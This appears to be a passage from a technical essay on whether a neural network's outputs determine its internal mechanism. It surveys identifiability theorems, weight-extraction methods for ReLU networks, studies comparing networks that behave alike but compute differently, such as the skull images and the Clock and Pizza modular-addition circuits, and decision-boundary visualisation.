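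This matters for decoding, a common way to study internals, in which a researcher fits a weighted sum of the hidden activations to estimate some quantity. Braun and colleagues fitted a decoder at the start of a random walk, and its error soon rose sharply although the network's outputs had not changed. In the adding network, a decoder that reads x₁ from the first unit would fail after the rotation. The rotation loses no information, so a newly fitted decoder would work.

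Other solutions differ in what they store. Some carry information about the input that the task doesn't need, then cancel it before the output. A researcher could decode that information even though it has no effect on the answer. When Braun and colleagues tested how well one network's hidden activations predicted another's, the result depended mainly on the type of solution and much less on whether the networks computed the same function.

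Identical behaviour does limit how much two models can differ internally. According to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), if two models behave the same and neither is degenerate in certain ways, an invertible affine map (a reversible mixing plus a constant shift) relates their final-layer activations. Those conditions have to exclude networks that carry extra unused information, since no invertible map could relate them to networks without it. The result covers only the final layer, so it doesn't determine the steps before that layer.

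Noise can also narrow the possibilities. A small error in the input has the same effect on the ReLU unit with weights 2 and 3 as on the equivalent one with weights 6 and 1, because both multiply it by 6. But if each weight receives a small independent error of typical size s, the mean squared error in the output at x = 1 is about s² times the sum of the squared weights, which is 13s² for the first unit and 37s² for the second. Among equivalent units, this error is smallest, at about 12s², when both weights are √6.

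Braun and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear networks. The solutions most robust to input noise, and those that do best on a second data set, can still have almost arbitrary hidden activations. The solutions most robust to noise in the weights are much more alike. Their hidden activations can differ by a rotation or reflection, but the training data fully determine how similar any two inputs' activations are. If training favours this kind of robustness, for instance by keeping the weights small, the hidden activations of real networks may be more constrained than their outputs alone require. A table of outputs wouldn't show this because it doesn't record how the network was trained.

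The researchers also tested a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units, trained on the MNIST digits. They adjusted its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images together resembled a picture of two elephants, while its answer to every training image stayed the same. This is weaker evidence than the linear result, because the scores behind those answers and the answers to other images could change. In a separate test, they changed the hidden layer without changing the function the network computes, for example by adding units with outgoing weights of zero, or by duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies.

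### Smooth networks whose outputs fix their weights

A ReLU network usually cannot undo an arbitrary mixing of its hidden units, because each unit applies its nonlinear function separately. In a linear network with 1,000 hidden units, the million entries of the mixing matrix Q can take almost any values without changing the outputs. In an otherwise similar ReLU network, the only freedom is to reorder the units and set 1,000 positive scales, one per unit, unless the network has some further redundancy.

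Héctor Sussmann (1992), in *Uniqueness of the Weights for Minimal Feedforward Nets with a Given Input-Output Map*, proved that the outputs of a tanh network with one hidden layer determine every weight except for the order and signs of the hidden units, provided no smaller network of the same type computes the same function. With ten hidden units, that leaves about 3.7 billion equivalent settings, all of which describe the same ten units. Charles Fefferman (1994) extended this to many layers in *Reconstructing a Neural Net from Its Output*. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) summarises his result as showing that, under certain conditions, the outputs of a tanh network determine both its architecture and its parameters, up to the standard symmetries.

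We can see why in a network with one input and one hidden layer. Its output is a constant plus a sum of terms c × tanh(wx + b), one for each hidden unit. On real inputs, these terms are smooth curves that blend together. But the formula can also be applied to complex inputs, where tanh becomes infinite at regularly spaced points called poles. Each unit produces a column of poles at real part −b/w, spaced π/|w| apart, and the strength of each pole is c/w. If no two units share a column, we can work out w, b and c for every unit from the columns, up to a joint change of sign. Fefferman's proof also uses singularities to identify the network, though their arrangement is much more complicated with more layers. Extending a measured curve to complex inputs magnifies tiny errors enormously, so the theorem shows what the outputs determine but doesn't give a practical way to find it.

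These theorems are consistent with the earlier example of the counting and comparing networks, whose outputs match on zeros and ones but not on fractions. Knowing every output means knowing only four numbers if both inputs must be 0 or 1. If the inputs can be any real numbers, it means knowing an entire surface, which contains far more information about the weights.

### Reconstructing a ReLU network from its creases

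Some of this information is easier to get from ReLU networks. A unit that contributes v × max(0, wx + b) creates a crease in the output at x = −b/w, where the slope changes by |w| × v. An observer can measure both the crease's position and the slope change from the outputs. In the earlier example, the observer would find a crease at zero and a slope change of 6, but couldn't tell whether the 6 came from 3 × 2 or 1 × 6.

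In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), Rolnick and Körding turned this into an algorithm for networks with several layers. The algorithm queries points along a long line through the input space. Where the slope changes, it queries closer and closer points until it locates the crease. It then finds more points nearby on the same crease and fits a flat surface to them.

A first-layer unit switches on where a weighted sum of the inputs crosses a threshold, so its crease is flat everywhere. The algorithm checks whether the crease still follows the fitted surface far away. If it does, the surface's equation gives the unit's weights up to scale and sign. The crease of a later unit bends where it crosses the crease of a unit in an earlier layer. The algorithm follows the later unit's crease across these crossings and measures the bends to find the weights between the two layers and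 the missing signs.

The method can be used without knowing the architecture in advance, because the pattern of bends shows which units come first. In experiments, Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers very accurately, including networks trained on MNIST. They also recovered most of the second layer of two-layer networks. When all layers have similar widths, they expected recovering the first layer to take only slightly more queries than there are parameters.

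The theorem behind the algorithm has exceptions. Two ReLU networks can compute the larger of two numbers as follows:

max(x, y) = max(0, x) − max(0, −x) + max(0, y − x)
max(x, y) = max(0, y) − max(0, −y) + max(0, x − y)

One network starts from x and adds any excess of y over x, and the other starts from y and adds any excess of x over y. They give the same output for every pair of real numbers, but reordering or rescaling their units cannot turn one into the other. In each network, the creases of the first two units cancel exactly, so only the crease where x equals y is visible in the output. Such exact cancellations have probability zero when weights are chosen at random, and the theorem excludes them. When the cancellation is nearly exact, the creases remain but are very faint.

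Other exceptions are not so rare. Consider a network with one input x, in which two first-layer units compute a = max(0, x − 1) and b = max(0, x), and a second-layer unit computes

max(0, 1 − 2b + wa)

When x is at most 1, a is zero, so w has no effect. When x is greater than 1, the second-layer unit is off for any w up to 2. Every value of w up to 2 gives the same function, so no query could reveal which value the network uses. Rolnick and Körding note that cases like this are one reason their algorithm misses a small fraction of second-layer weights.

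### What the observer has to know and be able to do

Reconstruction depends on being able to choose queries freely. For the ReLU unit in the previous section that detects a pattern in forty of 1,000 bits, an observer who can enter only zeros and ones needs hundreds of billions of queries. An observer who knows that the function is a single ReLU unit and can enter any real numbers needs about 1,002 to reveal the whole pattern. They first query a random list of 1,000 numbers between minus a million and a million, then the same list with every sign reversed. One of the two almost certainly turns the unit on, because reversing the signs reverses the sign of the weighted sum. They then raise each number in that list by 1 in turn, which changes the output by exactly that input's weight. A person who can only send text to a language model can't use this method, because the model accepts tokens,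 not arbitrary numbers.

The outputs must also be very precise, because the method compares slopes at closely spaced points. Rolnick and Körding acknowledge that adding noise to the outputs defeats it. Later researchers treated the problem as codebreaking, but many of their attacks have similar limits. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) observes that the fast attacks typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about sixteen significant digits, and work only on relatively small or simple ReLU networks. That paper's own image models are larger and use 16-bit arithmetic, which keeps about three digits.

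Knowledge of the architecture helps as well. According to *Reverse Engineering Deep ReLU Networks An Optimization-based Algorithm* (2023), a 2020 attack by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues assumes a known architecture, while Rolnick and Körding's method takes less computing time but many more queries. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) tries to remove the assumption from the codebreaking approach.

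Other work uses less detailed outputs. Early attacks needed the exact logits, the raw scores that a network gives each possible answer before it chooses the highest. The first attack to use only the chosen answer worked on limited models and took exponential time. A later one reportedly takes polynomial time, meaning the work grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) challenges that description.

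Researchers have also made some progress on attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from different tokens. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) cites a method that recovers the parameters of a single attention head with a number of queries proportional to the square of the input's dimension. The same work proved that the outputs determine the parameters of several heads together if the heads operate in perpendicular parts of the space. A full language model has many layers of such heads, with other components between them.

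### Why the weights are not yet an explanation

The positive and negative results are compatible because they start from different assumptions. Block allowed any mechanism, so he could always find another with the same behaviour. Moore's observer could determine a machine's behaviour only given a limit on its number of states. Sussmann, Fefferman, and Rolnick and Körding assumed a particular family of networks with real-valued inputs and little or no redundancy. Under those conditions, the outputs determine most or all of the weights. Their theorems don't rule out a network from another family with the same outputs. For example, a recurrent network, which processes its input in a loop, could have the same outputs as a feed-forward one.

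Recovering a network's weights from its outputs also requires substantial knowledge of the network's internals. Developers usually have that knowledge, but they also have the weights, so they don't need to recover them. Someone who recovered all 1.5 billion parameters of the largest GPT-2 model from its outputs would know the value of each one, as OpenAI did when training finished, but would still not know what they do together.

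Even in the counting network, the weights are only a short list of ones, a minus one and a minus two, and a person has to work out from the list that the network is counting. For a large network, this step takes most of the effort, and more than one explanation may fit the same weights.

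## Trained networks with the same outputs and different internals

Most of the examples so far use networks designed to show that two mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Researchers have also found several such pairs among networks trained in the ordinary way, but "the same behaviour" means different things in different studies. Two networks may have matching outputs at every plotted point, give the same answers with different underlying scores, or only be equally accurate, in which case they can make mistakes on different inputs. The looser the match, the more likely it is that a closer look at the outputs would distinguish the networks without anyone examining their internals.

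### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose whole behaviour can be shown in one image. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. The inputs are the horizontal position x, the vertical position y and the distance from the centre, which can be calculated from x and y. Evaluating the network at every position in a 256 by 256 grid produces the image. It shows the network's outputs at all 65,536 grid positions and omits only the positions between them, whereas a picture from an image generator is just one of that generator's many possible outputs.

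The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. The site showed a visitor 15 images, each drawn by a network, and the visitor picked the ones they liked. The site then produced the next generation by randomly altering the networks behind those images and sometimes combining two. The networks started small and grew, because an alteration could add a unit or a connection as well as change a weight. Other visitors could continue breeding from any published image. One line of descent led to an image of a skull. Its ancestors became symmetrical somewhere between the 20th and 36th steps, long before they looked like a skull.

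To make the second network, Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network in regular layers without changing its computation. Where a connection skipped layers, they added units that pass the number along unchanged. They replaced all the weights with random values and trained the network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. After 100,000 steps, the network drew the skull too. The two images look identical, although training only brings the error close to zero.

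A hidden unit also takes a value at every grid position, so its activations form an image. In the evolved network, these images become symmetrical in the early layers and mostly stay that way. Different units correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Only 24 of the images are distinct, because the others are copies being passed to a later layer. In the gradient-trained network, the images in all 12 layers below the output lack this symmetry. They are irregular, finely detailed patchworks that combine into a symmetrical skull only at the output.

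The evolved network can easily make the skull symmetric. Some Picbreeder units apply a bell-shaped function, which has the same value at x and −x, so anything computed only from y and the output of such a unit applied to x is the same on both sides. A network that never computes such a quantity has to fit the left and right halves of the skull separately.

The researchers then varied one weight at a time and redrew the image. In the evolved network, one weight controls how far the mouth opens, and another makes the skull wink. Most other changes keep the skull symmetric. In the gradient-trained network, changing a weight distorts the skull and almost always breaks its symmetry. The same contrast appeared for a butterfly and an apple. The evolved apple network has a weight that swings only the stem, while in the trained copy, weights that resize the apple also alter its stem.

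The two networks agree on practically every input but react differently when someone changes their weights. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle a single regularity such as symmetry, and entangled because features that ought to be independent change together. They argue that this could make a network worse at generalising, producing new variations and learning new things. The weight sweeps support this argument only indirectly, because a sweep changes one weight arbitrarily, whereas further training would change all the weights together to reduce an error.

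### Objections to the skull comparison

Kumar and colleagues report that they tried to choose sweeps that showed both networks at their best while keeping the printed selection representative. They published every sweep for all three images so that others can check the selection.

A more serious objection is that the symmetry may not appear in single units. Suppose one hidden unit computes max(0, x) and another computes max(0, −x). Each unit's image is lopsided, but their sum, |x|, is symmetrical. Someone examining the units one by one would miss the symmetry. This could easily happen in the skull networks, because some of their units pass numbers along unchanged, and a network can mix and unmix the activations of such units without affecting its outputs.

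The researchers replied with two tests. They first used principal component analysis to re-express each layer of the trained network along the directions in which its activations vary most. The resulting images were slightly more orderly, but still far less orderly than the evolved network's. Because this is only one of infinitely many ways to mix the units, they also varied groups of weights along random directions, which is equivalent to varying a single weight after a random rotation of the layer. The evolved network's images kept their symmetry and changed in recognisable ways, while the trained network's images became distorted.

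The random sweeps show that the trained network contains lopsided patterns that can affect its output, but they don't rule out a symmetrical combination of units that produces most of that output. Any weighted sum of symmetrical images is symmetrical, so a random sweep can hardly break the symmetry of a layer whose images are nearly all symmetrical. In the trained network, a random mixture would be lopsided even if such a combination existed, because the mixture would also include lopsided patterns.

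The networks also use an unusual mixture of activation functions, including sines and bell curves. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the training with only ReLU units, the hidden images contained recognisable skulls, overlaid with erratic fine patterns that cancel out by the last layer.

The comparison also does not fully isolate the effect of gradient descent, because the two networks came to draw the skull in different ways. An orderly network happened to draw it and people happened to like it, whereas the second network had to copy a finished picture. Kumar and colleagues accept that gradient descent may not be the cause of the difference. They cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley, who ran Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm with Picbreeder images as fixed targets and without people choosing images. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals, which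 suggests that aiming at a fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

These networks are tiny, and each draws only one picture. Kumar and colleagues call the setting a toy and leave open whether a network trained on many skulls would learn to compute the symmetry once. They also report a hint that large models have the same problem. The language model GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three trials with chickens, ducks and geese. They conclude that GPT-3 used different procedures for different objects, but a single adding procedure that sometimes received the wrong numbers would fail in the same way. Its successor, GPT-4, got such sums right, and they acknowledge that this doesn't settle whether it has one procedure or several that all work.

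### Two ways to add on a circle

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes networks that give the same answers to arithmetic problems. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and return the remainder after division by 59. For example, 30 + 49 = 79, so the answer is 20. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible pairs, few enough to tabulate all the answers.

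During training, the network learns an embedding for each number, a list of values that represents it. In many of the trained networks, the embeddings place the 59 numbers on one or more circles. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number that differs from circle to circle. With k = 1, the numbers run around the circle in order, like the hours on a 59-hour clock. A circle suits the task because adding 59 to a number leads back to the same point.

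Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found one algorithm that uses such circles, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. It adds the two angles in three steps:

1. Represent a by the point (cos wa, sin wa) and b by the point (cos wb, sin wb).
2. Find the point at the angle w(a + b), using the formulas
 cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb
 sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa × cos wb + cos wa × sin wb
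3. For each possible answer c, multiply the coordinates of this point by those of c's point and add the two products. The result is the logit

cos(w(a + b − c))

The logit is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other. In step 2, the network must multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. ReLU units can only approximate this product, but a transformer's attention multiplies such quantities directly.

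The second algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues discovered and named the Pizza, avoids this multiplication. It starts from the same two points but takes their average, which lies inside the circle. The standard formulas for adding two cosines or two sines give this average as

M = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

M therefore lies on a line through the centre at the angle w(a + b)/2, which is half the angle the network needs. Its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. If the cosine is negative, M lies on the opposite side of the centre, which adds a half turn to its angle. The network has to double the angle, so the half turn becomes a full turn and doesn't change the result.

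Absolute values are enough to double an angle, at least roughly, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every angle t. The two never differ by more than about 0.17. If m₁ and m₂ are the coordinates of M, then

|m₁| − |m₂| ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b))
(|m₁ + m₂| − |m₁ − m₂|)/√2 ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × sin(w(a + b))

Two ReLU units can compute each absolute value, since |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z). Comparing the result with each possible answer c, as in the Clock, gives the logit

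|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Trained networks use a more elaborate version of these sums, with much the same result.

The Pizza's logit is the Clock's multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between a and b. For a given pair, the factor is the same for every c, so it doesn't change which answer has the highest logit. The factor is never zero, because 59 is odd, so no two numbers are exactly opposite each other. In exact arithmetic, the two formulas therefore give the same answer for all 3,481 pairs.

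Three pairs that add up to 20 show the difference. With k = 1, the number 20 sits at about 122.0 degrees.

| Pair | Angle of the average | Its distance from the centre | Clock logit for 20 | Pizza logit for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 61.0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 20) | 61.0° | 0.485 | 1 | 0.485 |
| (30, 49) | 241.0° | 0.530 | 1 | 0.530 |

All three averages lie on one line through the centre, and doubling any of their angles gives 122.0 degrees, after subtracting a full turn for the last pair. The Clock gives the correct answer the same logit for all three pairs. The Pizza's logit for the correct answer is about half as large for (0, 20) as for (10, 10), because the points for 0 and 20 are far apart and their average is closer to the centre.

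### Telling the two apart by their logits

A plot of logits can distinguish the two algorithms, although a table of answers cannot. Zhong and colleagues plotted the correct answer's logit for every pair of inputs, with a − b along one axis and a + b along the other. They compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one whose attention they had fixed to weight both inputs equally. The logit depended mainly on a − b in the transformer with fixed attention, as the Pizza formula predicts, but not in the one with ordinary attention.

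To measure this, they defined distance irrelevance. They calculated the standard deviation of the correct logits among pairs with the same difference between a and b, averaged it over all differences, and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. The result is 0 if the difference determines the correct logit, and close to 1 if the difference barely helps predict it. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17, and the one with ordinary attention scored 0.85.

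These networks therefore behave the same only if we count their final answers as their outputs. Anyone who could see the logits could tell the networks apart without seeing any weights or activations.

Even so, the correct logits don't determine every step. A network could multiply the coordinates of M by those of a point at half of c's angle, add the products and take the absolute value. Its logit would be

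|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × |cos(w(a + b − c)/2)|

This variant's logit for the correct answer is the same as the Pizza's, so plots of the correct logits would look identical. The logits for wrong answers would differ. Zhong and colleagues report that trained networks don't commonly use this variant.

The researchers also had evidence from inside the networks. In the Clock, the effect of nudging a's embedding depends on b's, so nudging a and nudging b generally have different effects. In the Pizza, only the average of the two embeddings matters, so both nudges have the same effect. On a scale where 100% means identical effects, the network with fixed attention scored 99.4% and the one with ordinary attention scored 33.4%. The researchers also kept only one circle of the fixed-attention network's embeddings at a time and compared all 205,379 logits with the two formulas. For each of the three main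 circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula for about 75%.

The same test revealed a weakness of the Pizza. When a and b are almost opposite each other, M is close to the centre and small errors can change the answer. For the pair (0, 29) with k = 1, the factor is only 0.027. The fixed-attention network got 32.8% of pairs right with one circle, 91.4% with three, and all of them with three additional, weaker circles. The network with ordinary attention needed only three circles to get every pair right.

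Several circles help because a pair that is far apart on one is often close together on another. The fixed-attention network's main circles had k = 17, 3 and 44. The factor for (0, 20) on these circles is 0.73, 1.00 and 0.96 respectively, compared with 0.485 for k = 1.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention set between the two extremes. As the share of ordinary attention increased from one network to the next, the algorithm changed fairly abruptly from the Pizza to the Clock. In wider networks, the change came at a higher share. Some networks appeared to use the Pizza on some circles and the Clock on others. All the networks in this comparison answered every test pair correctly, so their accuracy did not show which algorithm they used.

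Networks also learn other algorithms besides these two. By Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion, only about 34% of their one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and about 12% or less of their networks with two to four layers did. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left the analysis of those networks to later work.

### Whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm

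McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both algorithms are versions of the same one, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem.

The exact theorem makes it possible to find an unknown number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first fact limits it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. This works because 91 is 7 × 13, and it can't work the same way for 59 because 59 is prime.

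The circles provide a substitute. On the circle with k = 17, neighbouring numbers differ by 7, because 17 × 7 is one more than a multiple of 59. A hidden unit that is active on a short arc around 20 therefore responds to 6, 13, 20, 27 and 34. On the circle with k = 3, neighbours differ by 20, and a similar arc around 20 contains 39, 0, 20, 40 and 1. Only 20 appears in both groups. McCracken and colleagues call such groups approximate cosets, and argue that the networks find the answer by combining several of them.

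They also calculated how many circles a network needs if its logits are sums of cosines, one for each circle. For 59 numbers, five randomly chosen circles give at least a 90% probability that the correct answer leads every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score. For 5,900 numbers, nine circles are enough. In trained networks of the Clock type, the Pizza type and a plain type without attention, the number of circles grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of possible inputs. After the researchers renumbered the inputs so that neighbours on each circle came next to each other, example units from all three types responded in qualitatively the same way.

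McCracken and colleagues accept that the low-level circuits can be very different. They compare the situation to a standard search procedure that one programmer implements with a linked list and another with a queue. Both sides therefore agree that one network multiplies where the other averages, but they disagree about whether that difference is large enough to count as two algorithms.

Which description is more useful depends on the question. The shared one explains why networks of every type use several circles and why the number of circles grows so slowly. But Zhong and colleagues' formula, unlike the shared description, predicts that a Pizza network will give a low score to a correct answer when the two inputs are nearly opposite. The calculation of how many circles are enough uses plain cosines, without the Pizza's extra factor, so its guarantee doesn't automatically apply to Pizza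 networks.

### A recurrent network and its feed-forward twin

Some pairs of systems match even in the exact probabilities of their outputs. The preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such pair, made of units that switch between +1 and −1 with some randomness. The first system is a recurrent network of four units. At each step, every unit takes the product of the other three, but random errors sometimes reverse the result, so the units are right with probabilities 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The second is a feed-forward chain. Its first unit is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each later unit copies the one before it correctly with probability about 0.697.

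In both systems, the experimenter sets the first unit and reads an output two steps later. In the recurrent system, the output is the first unit again. If the four units start at s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄ and no errors occur, the second, third and fourth units become

s₁s₃s₄, s₁s₂s₄ and s₁s₂s₃

At the next step, the first unit becomes the product of these three. s₂, s₃ and s₄ each appear twice in that product and cancel, while s₁ appears three times, which leaves s₁. With four chances of error along the way, the output equals the input with probability 0.577616, whatever the other units were at the start. In the chain, the output is the third unit, which receives the input through two noisy copies. He and colleagues chose the copying probability so that this output equals the input with the same probability.

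Repeating trials that set this input and read this output cannot distinguish the two systems. They match only at this delay; after one step or three, the recurrent system's output and the corresponding unit of the chain have different probabilities. But reading the output at another single delay wouldn't show whether a system contains feedback, because he and colleagues proved that for any recurrent network of this kind and any single delay, some feed-forward network matches it exactly. The feed-forward network has a separate layer of units for each time step, including the start, so imitating four units over two steps takes twelve units.

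Recording internal units quickly distinguishes the two systems in the original pair. Even with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, recording one unit halfway through gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials. Recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

### How much evidence a claim about mechanism needs

He and colleagues turned this contrast into a general theory of when an experiment can settle a claim about mechanism. The experimenter has a list of permitted actions, each of which sets some units, lets the system run and records others. One such claim is that the system's integrated information is above zero. Integrated information, a quantity from a contested theory of consciousness, measures the influence between a system's parts that would be lost even if the system were cut apart in the least damaging way. It is 0.28 bits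 for the recurrent system and zero for the chain.

The theory relies on a quantity called the information distance:

D* = max over w of min over θ′ of Σ wₐ × KL(Pₐ(θ), Pₐ(θ′))

Here θ is the true mechanism, θ′ is any mechanism that would make the claim false, and wₐ is the share of trials that use action a. Pₐ(θ) is the probability distribution over the results of action a under θ. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence that one trial provides for θ over θ′. D* is the evidence per trial against the θ′ that is hardest to rule out, if the experimenter divides the trials among the actions as well as possible.

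If D* is zero, any procedure that wrongly accepts the claim at most 5% of the time will also accept it at most 5% of the time when it is true, no matter how many trials it runs. If D* is positive, the experiment can settle the claim, but a procedure with error rate α that is sure to eventually accept the claim if it is true needs at least ln(1/α)/D* trials on average. For an error rate of 5%, that is about 3/D* trials. He and colleagues also proved that some procedures come close to this minimum when α is very small, even without prior knowledge of the mechanism.

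In these terms, underdetermination means that D* is zero for every action that only sets inputs and reads outputs. D* can also be zero when the experimenter records internal units. For example, if the experimenter never records one of the recurrent system's four units and looks only one step ahead, that unit's reliability doesn't affect the recording. Depending on that reliability, the integrated information could differ by as much as 1.13 bits with exactly the same data. In a similar system with two unrecorded units, recordings of any length determine only the product of two numbers that describe the units' reliability, much as the outputs of a ReLU unit determine only the product of its two weights. Setting one of the unrecorded units to a chosen value, even once, can distinguish systems in which that product is the same but the two numbers differ.

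### Equal accuracy with different numbers of parts

He and colleagues applied the same ideas to trained networks, counting the parts that carry a piece of information. They trained 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to read six bits and report after each one whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. Each sequence has only one correct set of answers, so the networks give the same answers on all 64 possible sequences, although the probabilities they assign to those answers can differ.

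The researchers used interchange interventions to find the units that matter. They ran a network on three bits, then replaced the activations of a chosen set of hidden units with those from a separate run, called the donor, on three other bits. The network then read three more bits. If the chosen units carry the information about odd and even, the final answer should fit the donor's bits followed by the last three. The researchers tested every set of units on all 512 combinations of bits and looked for the smallest set that produced this answer more than 90% of the time. The smallest set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

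A difference of one unit can matter less than it sounds, because the count depends on the 90% threshold. In one network, the count dropped from four to three during training when the best set of three units rose just above 90%, but the network's accuracy was 100% both before and after.

The language models in the study match only in accuracy. The researchers examined OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 model and five models of the same design that a Stanford project had trained the same way from different random starting points. Each test sentence names two people, describes one of them giving something away, and stops before naming the recipient. The model should continue with the other person's name. The researchers replaced the outputs of chosen attention heads, the separate parts that carry out attention within each layer, with those from a sentence with the opposite answer. They counted a success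 when the model then preferred that answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Success with the best single head | With the best pair | With the best three | Heads needed for 90% | Heads needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
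| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

These success rates come from sets drawn from the 14 most influential heads in each model, though the researchers confirmed the counts for 90% against all 144 heads. OpenAI's model clearly differs from the others, since its best pair of heads succeeds less than half the time. It was also trained differently, so the random starting point may not explain the difference.

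The five Stanford models look more alike than different. All need two heads to reach 90%, though the best pairs in seeds 49 and 343 only just do so, succeeding 90.7% and 90.5% of the time. Only these two models need a third head to reach 95%. Each model's pair has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 10, except in seed 777, where the second head is in layer 9. Head numbers within a layer are arbitrary, but the layers have a fixed order, so this similarity is unlikely to be an accident of labelling. However, two models could need the same number of heads in the same layers and use them to compute different things.

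A claim also takes more interventions to establish when the success rate is close to the threshold. The best three heads in OpenAI's model succeed 90.5% of the time, and by the formula for D*, confirming that this rate exceeds 90% takes at least about 20,000 interventions. The procedure from He and colleagues typically needed about 94,000. For seed 81, where the best pair succeeds 97.5% of the time, it needed 391. The common shortcut is to measure each candidate set on a batch of prompts and accept the claim if any set does well enough. When the claim was false by half a percentage point, this shortcut still accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

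In larger models, the researchers couldn't try every set of heads, so they searched for promising sets and tested them on fresh prompts. Showing that no smaller set is sufficient takes more work than finding one set that is, because every smaller set must be ruled out. The 3-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen2.5 needs three heads to exceed 90% on recalling the capitals of countries. The researchers used 100 interventions to show that three heads are enough and 331,456 to show that no pair is.

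The version with half a billion parameters also needs three heads for this task, but the one with 1.5 billion needs only two, although all three answer at least 99.9% of the questions correctly. This difference doesn't depend on the threshold. At 50%, the 1.5-billion-parameter version needs one head and the others need two each, and at 95% it needs two and the others need three each.

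## How faithful plots of trained classifiers are

A constructed example can show that a plot may miss structure, but not how much the usual plots of trained networks miss. Researchers can measure this for a trained classifier by comparing the plot with the classifier's outputs on inputs outside the plot. A plot's faithfulness depends on how its maker chose the inputs.

### Maps made by projection

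A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier switches from one answer to another. If each input has only two values, a flat plot can show the whole boundary. But a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a position on the plot doesn't correspond to any particular photograph, and whoever draws the plot has to choose one for each position.

Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019), in *DeepView*, do this in four steps:

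1. Place a few hundred real images on the page as dots, with images that the classifier treats similarly close together.
2. Lay a fine grid over the page and construct an image for each grid position.
3. Run the classifier on the constructed images.
4. Colour each position by the answer, using stronger colours where the classifier is more certain.

To decide how far apart two images should be, the program moves along the straight line between them in small steps. At each step it adds

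(1 − λ) × (change in the classifier's probabilities) + λ × (change in the pixels)

with λ set to 0.65. Two images of ships therefore count as far apart if the classifier answers "car" somewhere between them. A standard method called UMAP then arranges the dots so that near neighbours stay near. For the second step, the program constructs each image as a weighted average of reference images, one per dot, with most of the weight on the nearest dots. It chooses the references so that the position of each dot gives back roughly the original image.

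The plot therefore corresponds to a curved, two-dimensional sheet in the space of images. The colours show the classifier's actual predictions on that sheet. But the plot can't show a boundary that lies off the sheet, even one very close to a plotted image.

Schulz and colleagues tested a map of 300 CIFAR-10 photographs, using a classifier with 91.7% accuracy. For images they had used to fit the map, the colour at each image's dot matched the classifier's answer to the real image 99.5% of the time. For images they had held back, it matched 83.3% of the time. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, the two figures were 98.6% and 95.0%. These figures don't cover the areas between the dots, where there is no real image to compare with.

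A dot's five nearest neighbours predicted the classifier's answer for that dot 96.3% of the time when the distance included the classifier's probabilities, compared with 18.3% when UMAP used only the pixels. This is a good reason to include the probabilities. But because they helped to place the dots, the neat islands of colour are partly a product of the method and don't show that the classes are well separated among the images themselves.

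Duch (2018), in *Coloring black boxes*, describes a simpler method that plots only the outputs. Each class is assigned a corner of a polygon, and each input's position depends on the network's outputs for all the classes. With three classes, an input lands in the centre whether its outputs are all 1 or all 0. Duch accepts that a faithful picture of a high-dimensional mapping isn't possible.

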